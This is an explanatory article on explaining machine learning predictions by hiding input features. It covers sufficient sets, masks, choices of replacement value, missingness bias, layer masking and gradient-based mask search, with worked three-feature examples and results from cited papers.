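# Explaining models by restricting which input features they can observe

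## What it means to explain a prediction by hiding inputs

A machine learning model makes a prediction from many input features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the columns of a patient's record. One way to explain the prediction is to hide some of the features and run the model again. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "dog", and still does so when everything except the dog's face is hidden. The pixels of the face are then a sufficient set, which is a group of features that keeps the prediction the same, or nearly so, when the rest are hidden.

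A more common approach leaves the whole input visible and gives every feature a score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes, for each pixel, how much a class score would change if that pixel changed slightly, and shows the results as a map over the image. Such scores are quick to compute, but it is often unclear what they mean. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi) gives the example of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The map for such a classifier is its list of weights, so every image gets the same map.

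Anyone can test a sufficient set by hiding the other features, running the model and comparing the two predictions, but the set gives less detail than graded scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that work by removing features, and treats a selected set as a coarse score with only two values, in or out. Covert, Lundberg and Lee warn that a selection method may pick one of a group of correlated features and drop the others, which can mislead readers into thinking the dropped features are irrelevant.

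A mask is a list with one number per feature, where 1 shows the feature, 0 hides it, and a value in between lets part of it through (a soft mask). The selector is the network or procedure that receives the whole input and outputs the mask. The predictor makes the prediction from the masked input alone. Most predictors need an input of full length, so a replacement value, such as a grey pixel or a blank token, takes the place of each hidden feature.

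### A three-feature example

Suppose an input has three independent features, x1, x2 and x3, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The label is x1 if x3 is negative and x2 otherwise. Assume the model has learned this rule perfectly.

Here x3 is a switch feature. It matters because the range it falls in determines which other feature is relevant. Medical data may contain similar features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes predicting death among patients with chest pain, where a blood test for troponin measures injury to the heart. Cardiac imaging is the informative next test if the result is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal.

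If only x1 is shown, it predicts the label with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%. Half the time x3 is negative and the label is x1. The rest of the time the label is x2, which matches x1 by chance half the time. By symmetry x2 does equally well, while x3 alone does no better than chance. No single feature determines the label, so any sufficient set has at least two features. Two are always enough: x3 and the feature it selects. When x1 and x2 agree, those two are also enough, because the label is their shared value whatever the value of x3, so the smallest sufficient set need not be unique.

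In symbols, the goal for a given input x is to find the smallest set S with

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x)

where x_S stands for the values of the features in S, and p(y | x_S) for the probabilities of each label y given those values alone. Jethani and colleagues state the goal in this form and note that p can stand for two things. It can be the true relation between inputs and labels in the data, in which case S explains the data, or it can be the output of a trained model, in which case S explains the model.

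Preserving the model's probabilities is stricter than preserving only its answer. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) draws this distinction for the steps of a model's written reasoning, and it also applies to input features. In the three-feature example, the label always equals x1 or x2, so on every input the best guess from some single feature is correct. But that guess has a probability of only 75%, while the full input gives certainty. One feature is therefore enough to preserve the answer, but the equation above requires two. A third standard, stricter in a different way, requires the answer to stay the same for every possible value of the hidden features.

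### Measuring the loss in bits

Exact equality is rare outside toy examples, so most methods need a measure of how far p(y | x_S) falls from p(y | x). The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a true distribution p and an assumed distribution q it is

D(p || q) = sum over y of p(y) × log2( p(y) / q(y) )

The notes *2.3 Relative Entropy and Mutual Information* describe relative entropy as the inefficiency of assuming the distribution q when the true distribution is p. If a coin has two heads but someone assumes it is fair, they give heads a probability of 1/2 instead of 1, and the relative entropy is log2(1 / 0.5), or one bit. The measure is not symmetric. If they assume the coin has two heads when it is fair, the relative entropy is infinite because they ruled out tails, which can occur.

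In the three-feature example, showing only x1 gives a probability of 0.75 that the label equals x1. The divergence is log2(1 / 0.75), about 0.42 bits, if the true label equals x1, and log2(1 / 0.25), or 2 bits, if it doesn't. Weighting these values by how often each case occurs gives an average loss of about 0.81 bits.

Mutual information measures how much the shown features contribute. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) defines it as how much observing one random event reduces uncertainty about another, counting one bit for each halving of the remaining probability. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty, and looking at the coin removes all of it. A report from a friend who is right three times in four removes about 0.19 bits, and x1 indicates the label with the same reliability. The 0.19 bits supplied by x1 and the 0.81 bits lost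 by hiding the other features add up to the one bit that the full input supplies.

The table gives the figures for selections that stay the same on every input.

| Features shown | Best possible accuracy | Mutual information with the label |
|---|---|---|
| none, or x3 alone | 50% | 0 bits |
| x1 alone, or x2 alone | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| any two | 75% | 0.5 bits |
| all three | 100% | 1 bit |

Showing a second feature adds information but doesn't improve accuracy. With x1 and x3 shown, the label is certain when x3 is negative and a coin toss otherwise. Accuracy still averages 75%, but a reader can now tell which cases are certain.

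A fixed selection S of features should make p(y | x_S) equal p(y | x). *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) contains a theorem that this holds exactly when S shares as much information with the label as the full input does. *MinShap* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that the hidden features are independent of the label once the features in S are known. In this example, only the full set of three features meets either condition. A selector that chooses features separately for each input can reach 100% accuracy with two, by showing x3 and the feature it points to. However, choosing per input risks leakage, because the pattern of the mask may itself carry information about the label.

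### Size against accuracy

Showing the whole input always preserves the prediction, as *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) points out, so sufficiency alone explains nothing. The set must also be small, and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) notes that the literature usually considers smaller sets more useful. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features. Suppose a model answers "yes" when an input has feature a or has both b and c, and this input has all three. Then {b, c} is subset-minimal because neither feature is sufficient without the other, but it is not cardinally minimal because {a} is also sufficient and has fewer features.

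When some loss of accuracy is acceptable, the method needs a rule for trading it against size. Write u(S) for how well the prediction survives when the model receives only S, and |S| for the number of features in S. Covert and colleagues find three versions of the rule in use:

- take the smallest S for which u(S) reaches a chosen threshold t;
- take the S with the highest u(S) among sets of exactly k features;
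- take the S with the highest value of u(S) − λ|S|, where λ is a price per feature.

These versions can give different explanations for the same prediction. Take the input x1 = +1, x2 = +1, x3 = −1, and let u(S) be the probability given to the correct label. The best set of each size scores 0.5 with no features, 0.75 with one and 1 with two. A threshold of 0.9 yields a pair, and k = 1 yields x1 or x2. A penalty of λ per feature yields a pair if λ is below 0.25 and an empty set if λ is above it. No value of λ makes a single feature the unique best choice, so a user who wants a one-feature explanation needs another version, such as k = 1.

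### Sufficient, necessary and used

The same input, with x1 and x2 both +1, x3 at −1, and a label of +1, shows the difference between three properties that are easy to confuse. Suppose two programs implement the rule. Program A reads x3 first and then the feature it points to. Program B reads x1 and x2 first, returns their shared value if they agree, and reads x3 only if they differ. The programs return the same label on all eight possible inputs, but on this one A reads x3 and x1, while B reads x1 and x2.

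Both pairs are sufficient for both programs, because sufficiency depends only on outputs. {x1, x2} is therefore a sufficient set for program A, even though it contains a feature the program never read and omits one it did read. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model used, and sufficiency does not guarantee that.

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) defines a feature's value as necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the output. Flipping x1 turns the label to −1, so x1 is necessary here but not sufficient. Although Program A used x3, flipping it does not change the label, because x2 has the same value as x1. If x2 had been −1, flipping x3 would have changed the label, so x3 would have been necessary too.

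For whole sets of features, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) compares the prediction with a baseline, the average output when every feature is hidden. A set is sufficient if showing it alone keeps the average output close to the original prediction, and necessary if hiding it alone brings the average output close to the baseline. In the example, the baseline probability of +1 is 50%. The pair {x1, x3} is sufficient but not necessary, because hiding it leaves x2 visible, which still raises the probability to 75%. Fong and Vedaldi had already applied the same contrast to images. Their "preservation game" is a search for the smallest region that keeps the class score, and their "deletion game" is a search for the smallest region whose removal destroys it.

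*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* combines sufficiency and necessity by minimising a weighted sum of the shortfalls in each, and its experiments find important features that either criterion alone can miss. On the three-feature input, the smallest set with no shortfall of either kind is {x1, x2}, because revealing only these two determines the label and revealing only x3 gives no information about it. So even the combined criterion picks the wrong pair for program A. The Shapley value, which averages the gain from revealing a feature over every order in which the features could be revealed, also misses x3. It is 0.375 for x1, 0.125 for x2 and exactly 0 for x3.

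In propositional logic, necessity and sufficiency are converses, so if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) observes that this fails for causes, since when x is a necessary cause of y, y is not a sufficient cause of x.

Whether a set of features is sufficient also depends on which inputs are considered possible. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives an example with two inputs and two listed states, where either input alone determines the right action. If all four combinations are allowed, only the first input determines it. Similarly, if x1 and x2 always agreed in the data, x1 alone would be sufficient and the switch would be irrelevant. Covert and colleagues note that when a method fills in hidden features according to patterns in the data, a feature can appear important even though the model doesn't use it. For example,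 if x2 were a copy of x1, a model that reads only x1 would still seem to depend on x2.

### Explaining a trained model or building a masked one

A post hoc explanation examines a trained model without changing it, and its result depends on the test conditions. *MiSS* (2026), a method for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, limits its guarantee to one input, one way of dividing that input into parts, one way of altering the hidden parts and one threshold. It does not claim causal necessity beyond these conditions. Another difficulty is that a model trained on whole inputs may never have been given a masked one.

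The alternative is to build the restriction into the model, so that the predictor receives only the shown features and the mask for every prediction. The selector still processes the full input, so the restriction applies to the predictor and not to the whole system. Some methods fall between the two designs. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) explain an existing model by training a selector together with a new predictor, which learns to reproduce the existing model's output from the shown features. This leaves the existing model unchanged, but the selections are evaluated with the new predictor instead of the model being explained.

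The methods developed roughly in order from testing a finished model to training a selector and a predictor together. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of an image to find which ones mattered for its classification. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), they moved a grey square across the image in fixed steps and recorded the change in the network's activations at each position, producing a heat map. The square tests one patch at a time. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi replaced it with a soft mask over the whole image, adjusted by gradient descent for each picture, and Dabkowski and Gal trained a network to output such masks in a single pass. For text, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola had already trained a selector and a predictor together in 2016. In 2018 Chen and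 colleagues introduced L2X, which shows a fixed number of features chosen to maximise their mutual information with the model's output. INVASE, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2019, instead penalises each feature shown, so the number can vary from one input to the next.

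## What the model receives in place of a hidden feature

The value that replaces a hidden feature affects the model's prediction, so two people who hide the same features but choose different replacement values can reach different conclusions about the same model.

Write f for the model, S for the shown features, H for the hidden ones, and F(x_S) for the prediction once replacements have filled H. Covert and colleagues list more than a dozen replacements, and most are versions of these four:

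- a constant r, such as zero, the feature's mean or a grey pixel: F(x_S) = f(x_S, r);
- an independent draw, which takes random values from the data without regard to the shown features: F(x_S) = the average of f(x_S, X_H), with X_H drawn from p(X_H);
- a conditional draw, which takes random values that fit the shown features: the same average, with X_H drawn from p(X_H | x_S);
- a "missing" flag: F(x_S) = f(x ⊙ m, m), where m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies each feature by its entry in m.

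One method replaces each hidden feature with zero and flags it in a mask, so the model can distinguish a hidden blood test from one with a result of zero. This works only for a model that takes the mask as an extra input.

Covert and colleagues argue that a feature is fully removed only if its original value has no effect on F(x_S). Some common replacements fail this test. Blurring part of an image leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many masked copies of an input, replaces a hidden category in tabular data with a random different one. If the feature has only two values, the replacement is always the other value, which reveals the original.

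### Constants

In the three-feature example, the label is x1 if x3 is negative and x2 otherwise. Zero is not negative, so a model that follows this rule literally predicts x2 whenever 0 replaces x3. The mean of x3 is also zero, so replacing x3 with its mean has the same effect.

Suppose the model receives only x2, with 0 in place of x3 and a random value in place of x1. It always returns x2, so x2 appears sufficient on its own. If it receives only x1, with 0 in place of x3 and a random value in place of x2, it returns the random value, so x1 appears worthless. Averaging over both values of x3 removes this asymmetry. The output then matches the shown feature 75% of the time, whether that feature is x1 or x2.

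The error is harder to notice when only x3 is hidden. If 0 replaces x3, the model returns x2, which is correct on 75% of inputs, the highest accuracy possible without x3. But the model gives its answer a probability of 100% on every input, including the 25% where it is wrong. Averaging over x3 instead gives each label a probability of 50% when x1 and x2 differ.

Constants that look empty to people can carry information for a network. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) gave a classifier images made entirely of replacement values. An uninformative image should produce nearly equal scores for all classes, but the classifier confidently predicted some class for most of the replacements.

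Picard and colleagues also show that the choice of replacement matters for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. Replacing pixel i with zero lowers the score by w_i x_i. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel raises the score by w_i / 2 on average. Using zeros therefore ranks pixels by weight times brightness, while adding noise ranks them by weight alone, so a scoring method that is optimal under one replacement can be suboptimal under the other.

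### Independent and conditional draws

Independent and conditional draws give the same result when the features are independent, as they are in the original example. Now suppose that x1 and x2 agree on 90% of inputs, and that the model receives only x1 = +1. Half the time x3 is negative and the output is +1. The rest of the time the output is x2, and the two kinds of draw differ:

- independent draws make x2 equal to +1 half the time, so the probability of an output of +1 is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%;
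- conditional draws make x2 equal to +1 in 90% of cases, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95%.

The second figure is the actual frequency of +1 among inputs with x1 = +1. But conditional draws can make a feature look important even when the model doesn't use it. If a model returns x1 and receives only x2 = +1, conditional draws give a 90% probability of +1. Independent draws give 50%, which correctly indicates that x2 doesn't affect the output.

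*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes independent draws as "true to the model" and conditional draws as attempts to stay "true to the data". *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. Independent draws would suit an auditor checking whether a lending model uses a particular column, while conditional draws would suit a doctor deciding which test results would have been enough to predict the model's output.

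A sufficient set is defined as one with p(y | x_S) = p(y | x), which calls for drawing the hidden features from their distribution given the observed ones. Covert and colleagues argue that this is also the only option consistent with the axioms of probability. These axioms require, for example, that the prediction without x3 equal the average of the predictions with x3, weighted by how likely each value of x3 is. Filling in zero breaks this rule in the three-feature example.

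Independent draws can either copy all the hidden values from one random row of the data or draw each value separately. For a model that outputs "yes" when x1 and x2 agree, hiding both features gives "yes" 90% of the time with whole rows and 50% of the time with separate draws. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that separate draws produce even more unrealistic inputs, but the analysts in its study rated explanations based on separate draws the clearest.

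Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much the choice matters on real tables. For every combination of hidden features, they took the squared difference between the model's full prediction and its estimate from the shown features. In the Abalone shellfish data, where the seven continuous measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, the error was 8.679 with independent draws and about 1.14 with the best conditional estimates. In the Adult census data, where the numerical columns have an average correlation of 0.06, the errors were 0.041 and just under 0.03. This measure favours conditional estimates by construction, because the conditional average has the smallest squared error of any estimate. It therefore shows how far the approaches diverge, but not which one suits a given purpose.

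Conditional draws are also harder to produce, since nobody knows the true distribution. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) approximates them using the k training examples closest to the input on the shown features. It copies those examples' values for the hidden features into the input and averages the model's outputs. In the correlated example, the neighbours of an input with x1 = +1 also have x1 = +1, and about 90% of them have x2 = +1. When many features are shown, an input may have no close neighbours, and any error in the estimated distribution carries over into the explanation.

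For images, a generative model can fill in the hidden region. Balasubramanian and Feizi, in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the generator may paint the snout back in. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. The generator fills the hidden region with snow whether that region contained snow or the dog. This is reasonable as a conditional prediction, because the rest of the picture already implied snow, but it makes the test useless for discovering that the classifier relies on snow.

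### The out-of-distribution objection

Constants and independent draws often create inputs that are out of distribution (unlike anything in the training data). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the model's behaviour on such inputs is extrapolation and is little evidence of how it handles real ones. If hiding a region changes the prediction, the cause may be the lost evidence or the unfamiliar input. Realistic replacements reduce the problem, but they require another model whose accuracy needs checking.

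One reply is that f has a value for every input, and that a feature which changes this value has a real effect however odd the input is. This is convincing for a short program such as the three-feature rule, but less so for an image network, because nothing in training determined what it should do with a photograph that is mostly black. The unusual inputs also create a security problem. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) notes that a dishonest developer could exploit them to conceal a model's use of race or gender, for example by making the model behave fairly on masked inputs and unfairly on real ones.

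Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without making images unrealistic. They tested eleven replacements on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They measured how much each one reduced the class scores and how far the altered image was from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also moved images further from the training data. The group's own replacement, an image optimised so that the network's last layer receives only zeros, achieved a better balance, but a separate image has to be optimised for each network.

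This objection applies especially to sufficient sets because they leave most of the input hidden. Picard and colleagues compared an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the most important pixels, with a deletion test, which starts from the full image and removes them. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. A search for a small sufficient set mostly evaluates the same kind of images as the insertion test.

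### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues use the term missingness bias for errors that come from what replaces the hidden features rather than from the features that remain. They blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions had little to do with the content. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so lost evidence cannot be the main cause.

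The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, rankings made with two different colours agreed little more than random rankings would. Training the network with half of the patches hidden reduced the bias, and vision transformers can avoid replacement by dropping the hidden patches.

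Sridhar and colleagues give a medical example in which a classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas, even though the tumour remains visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on full inputs:

missingness bias = D(class frequencies on masked inputs || class frequencies on full inputs)

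Here D is the KL divergence. If a classifier labels half of the full scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 × log2(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.53 bits. The measure can miss errors in opposite directions, because they can cancel out and leave the frequencies unchanged. It also counts an ideal predictor as biased when every feature is hidden, because that predictor always chooses the most common class.

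To reduce the bias, Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and replace its output scores z with Wz + b. They fit the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the network's prediction on the full input, with separate corrections for different masking rates. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this often reduced the bias more than retraining on masked inputs, although retraining did better on the brain scans. The correction takes little compute, but the resulting explanation describes the network and the correction together.

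### Layer masking in convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it cannot simply skip a region. If zeros fill the hidden region, the filters respond to the sharp border around it as if it were an edge in the picture. Layer masking, the method of Balasubramanian and Feizi, prevents this by passing the mask through the network along with the image. Each convolutional or pooling layer involves three steps:

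1. Set the hidden cells to zero, then fill those next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours. Repeat, moving inwards, until the filled strip is as wide as the filter.
2. Apply the layer's usual filter g to the padded input.
3. Update the mask, marking an output cell as visible if at least one visible cell contributed to it.

The layer maps the pair (x, m) to (g(Pad(x, m)), MaxPool(m)). When the network averages each feature map into one number near the end, the method divides by the visible share of the map so that a small visible area does not produce weak signals. The method never uses the original hidden pixels in the calculation and leaves the weights unchanged.

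Balasubramanian and Feizi tested the method on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. With half of the 16 × 16 patches hidden at random, accuracy stayed above 70%. The table compares layer masking with black and grey replacements. The first three columns give the area under the accuracy curve as more of the image is hidden, which is roughly the average accuracy. The last column gives the accuracy after greying out the 20 regions LIME ranks highest, and a lower figure indicates a better explanation.

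| Method | Random patches first | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Accuracy without LIME's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 | 0.701 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 | 0.609 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 | 0.334 |

With black or grey patches, hiding random parts of the picture disrupted the network's predictions more than hiding the most relevant parts. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to the shape of the hidden area, because scattered squares resemble a maze or a crossword while the relevant patches tend to form one connected area. With layer masking, hiding the most relevant parts was more disruptive, as expected. The LIME result is harder to interpret because the test itself greys out regions, so the same bias could affect it. LIME's scores also matched the outlines of the labelled objects better with layer masking, but that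 comparison assumes the network was using the object.

Both the padding and the repetition across layers contribute to layer masking's advantage over grey. Averaged over several ways of dividing and hiding the image, the area under the curve was 0.440 for grey and 0.560 for full layer masking. Layer masking's area fell to 0.450 when zeros replaced the averaged neighbours, and to 0.510 when the masking stopped after the first two blocks of layers.

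Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested whether a mask's outline helps the network identify the object behind it. They first covered each object, such as a pair of sunglasses, with a mask of exactly the same shape. They then cut the mask into four pieces and moved them to opposite corners, which hid the same area but destroyed the outline. If the network doesn't use the outline, it should do much worse with the intact mask, because that mask covers the whole object. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, so the network relied least on shape under this method. With black masks, the network often classified a prairie grouse as a "black grouse", so a mask's colour can also cause errors.

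Training a network on images with grey patches makes it much more robust to grey replacements, but does not guarantee that the mask becomes neutral. In the same experiment, a ResNet-50 trained this way still relied on the mask's outline for classes such as sunglasses.

### Training a substitute on masked inputs

A more general solution is to train a new predictor, g(x ⊙ m, m), on inputs with many different masks, so that masked inputs are no longer out of distribution. Marking features as missing is not enough without such training, as Olsen and Christensen found with TabPFN, a model for tables that learns from examples supplied with each query. TabPFN accepts missing values, but its training data probably contained few tables with entire columns missing. On the Abalone data, one version had an error of 6.501 when the query had missing columns but the examples were complete. The error fell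 to 1.191 when the examples also had missing columns.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, trained such a predictor to compare ways of ranking features by usefulness. For each training example, they drew a masking rate u uniformly between 0 and 1, then hid each feature independently with probability u. They also hid all features in an extra 5% of cases and showed all features in an extra 15%.

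The rate is drawn anew each time because a fixed rate of one half would hide a similar number of features in most masks. With 64 features, nearly all masks would hide between 20 and 44 of them, and the predictor would almost never be trained on small sets. Drawing the rate uniformly makes every number of hidden features from 0 to 64 equally likely, before counting the extra cases. Training with random masks also helps prevent leakage, and the REAL-X method uses them for this purpose.

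The added flexibility can reduce accuracy. Zhang and Bates showed the masked predictor all features and compared it with a model trained only on full inputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the masked predictor's accuracy was 56.79%, compared with 60.97% for the ordinary model. Accuracy was about two points lower on a forestry dataset and differed by less than one point on the other six real datasets. For the image datasets, the features were groups of channels inside a frozen network, so the results do not show how well the procedure handles hidden pixels.

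The new predictor can be about as accurate as the original model and still rely on different features. If x1 and x2 always agree in the data, a model that reads only x1 has the same accuracy as one that reads only x2. An explanation based on a predictor trained on the true labels therefore describes that predictor, or at best the data, rather than the original model. Balasubramanian and Feizi raise this objection to retraining in general, and add that retraining takes a lot of computation when the masks vary widely in shape.

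The alternative is to train the substitute on the original model's outputs instead of the true labels. For each input x and random mask m, training reduces the squared error

( f(x) − g(x ⊙ m, m) )²

The best possible g returns the average of f(x) over all inputs that share the shown features, the same result as perfect conditional sampling. In the original three-feature example, with f giving the probability of +1 and only x1 = +1 shown, g returns 0.75. If training brings g close to this average, g can replace f when features are hidden. The simplest check is to compare g with f on full inputs, where the two should agree, but a good match there does not show that g is accurate when only a few features are shown.

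Even a perfect match has the same limits as conditional draws, because g can reproduce f's output from a feature that f never uses.

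## Searching for a small sufficient mask with the model left unchanged

After choosing a replacement value, the next step is to find the set. With three features, a computer can try all eight possible sets, but an image cut into a 7 × 7 grid has more than 500 trillion. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* notes that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm is fast in every case.

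Many methods therefore search over soft masks. These masks can change by small amounts, so the gradient of the model's output indicates, for every feature at once, whether showing slightly more of it would help.

### Gradient descent on a mask

Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019), in *NeuroMask*, describe a simple version for images. The model's weights stay fixed, and the method adjusts only the mask:

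1. Give each pixel a random number w between −20 and 20, and convert it to a mask value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−w)).
2. Multiply each pixel by its mask value, so that a value of 0 turns the pixel black.
3. Run the frozen model on the masked image and add up three weighted terms: a prediction loss, a size penalty and a smoothness penalty.
4. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every w, and move each w a small step in the direction that lowers the total.
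5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

The prediction loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to its originally chosen class when it sees the masked image. The size penalty pulls every w towards −20, where the mask value is practically zero. The smoothness penalty grows when w changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. The result is still a soft mask, so a user who wants a definite set of pixels picks a cut-off, such as 0.5, and shows only the pixels with mask values above it.

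The three-feature example is small enough to follow by hand. Take the input x1 = +1, x2 = +1, x3 = −1, and treat each mask value as the probability of showing that feature. The average probability of the correct label is then

u = 0.5 + 0.25 × (m1 + m2 + m3 × (m1 − m2))

In an example with a penalty of 0.1 per feature, all three mask values start at 0.5. The gradient of u minus the penalty is +0.275 for m1, +0.025 for m2 and −0.1 for m3. The first step therefore shows more of x1 and x2 and less of x3, and further steps lead to the mask (1, 1, 0), which leaves out the switch feature. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) ends at (1, 0, 1). Both masks preserve the prediction with two features, and the starting point alone determines which one the search finds.

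### Deleting the evidence or preserving it

The deletion and preservation games of Fong and Vedaldi use the same kind of search with different losses. Write f_c(x, m) for the score of class c after the mask m has removed part of the image x, |m| for the total amount shown and |1 − m| for the total amount removed:

- deletion: minimise λ|1 − m| + f_c(x, m)
- preservation: minimise λ|m| − f_c(x, m)

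The penalty λ applies to what the mask removes in the deletion game and to what it keeps in the preservation game. The two games can produce quite different masks when the evidence is redundant. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the label "dog", a preservation mask needs to keep only one of them, while a deletion mask has to remove both.

Fong and Vedaldi mainly used the deletion game. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Obscuring a box around the spoon cut the class score from 0.610 to 0.015, while obscuring the jar cut it only to 0.351. They suggest that the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars.

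### Why unconstrained masks find artefacts

A mask with one value per pixel has tens of thousands of adjustable values, enough to form patterns that disrupt the network without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a coffee cup, and the score for "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to zero. In another, the mask left the maypole visible but added sharp shapes to the sky, and the score for "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to zero. Both masks succeed at the deletion game by exploiting the network's behaviour on images unlike its training data, so they don't locate the evidence for the original prediction.

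Fong and Vedaldi counter this in several ways:

- **Blur.** The mask blurs the image instead of inserting a flat colour or noise, so it has less sharp contrast to draw with.
- **Jitter.** Each step shifts the image under the mask by up to three pixels at random. A pattern that works only in perfect alignment no longer lowers the loss.
- **Coarse masks.** The search adjusts a 28 × 28 mask, then enlarges it eight times and smooths it. This leaves 784 values to adjust instead of about 50,000.
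- **A smoothness penalty.** Abrupt changes in the mask add to the loss.

The full deletion loss is

λ1|1 − m| + λ2 × (sum over pixels of |∇m|³) + (average of f_c over random shifts)

where ∇m is the rate at which the mask changes from one pixel to the next. The search takes 300 steps per image.

If the masks still depended on fine artefacts, simplifying them should ruin their effect. Fong and Vedaldi blurred their masks further, thresholded them at various levels to get simple shapes, and applied the shapes to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The class scores still fell quickly, even when the shapes contained a constant colour or noise instead of blur. However, the restrictions on the masks also led to poor maps for very small objects.

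### Setting the size or the score

The result still depends on λ1 and λ2, and there is no natural way to weigh area, smoothness and class score against each other. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) fix the area instead. For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, they search for the mask with the highest class score. They then report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the full image. To hold the area constant, they sort the mask values and penalise their distance from a list of zeros followed by ones, with the number of ones set by the target area. This also pushes the values towards 0 or 1.

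Fong and colleagues argue that such a mask is informative because every smaller mask fails to reach the threshold. We can conclude this from the search only if it has found the best mask of each size, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Maximising the score can also raise it above the score for the whole image, as happened when the model saw only about 15% of a porcupine photograph.

SEAMS, a more recent method from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), penalises both increases and decreases in the model's output. It minimises the squared difference between the model's outputs on the masked and original images, plus a penalty on the mask's size. It fills the hidden region with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image.

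To compare methods, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10% of pixels that each one ranked highest and estimated the rest from their surroundings. On a vision transformer, the average probability of the original class was 74.2% with SEAMS and 23.7% with the 2019 fixed-area method. With the 500 search steps used in this test, SEAMS took 49.4 seconds per image. Cutting the search to 50 steps reduced the time to 4.9 seconds and, on a subset of 100 images, raised the average probability from 73.1% to 79.6%. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer searches produce sparser masks, which rank fewer pixels. A test that always keeps 10% of the image therefore penalises a method for finding a smaller set.

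### Masks for text

Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, apply the search to text as well as images. Their method, MaRC, looks for a rationale, meaning the passages that support a prediction. It combines three requirements: the rationale should be sufficient for the prediction, comprehensive (the remaining words should not support the same prediction) and compact. For a class c, the loss is

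−log p(c | shown words) + log p(c | remaining words) + size penalty + smoothness penalty

The first two terms combine the preservation and deletion games. The size penalty is proportional to the square of the average mask value. For compactness, each word i has a weight w_i and a width s_i, and the mask value of word j is

m_j = sigmoid( sum over i of w_i × exp( −(i − j)² / s_i ) )

In MaRC, a word with a large width raises or lowers its neighbours' mask values along with its own. The smoothness penalty is lower when widths are large, so the words of a phrase such as "not good" are more likely to be kept or hidden together. MaRC hides a word by blending its numerical representation with that of a padding token, which the model has learned to ignore.

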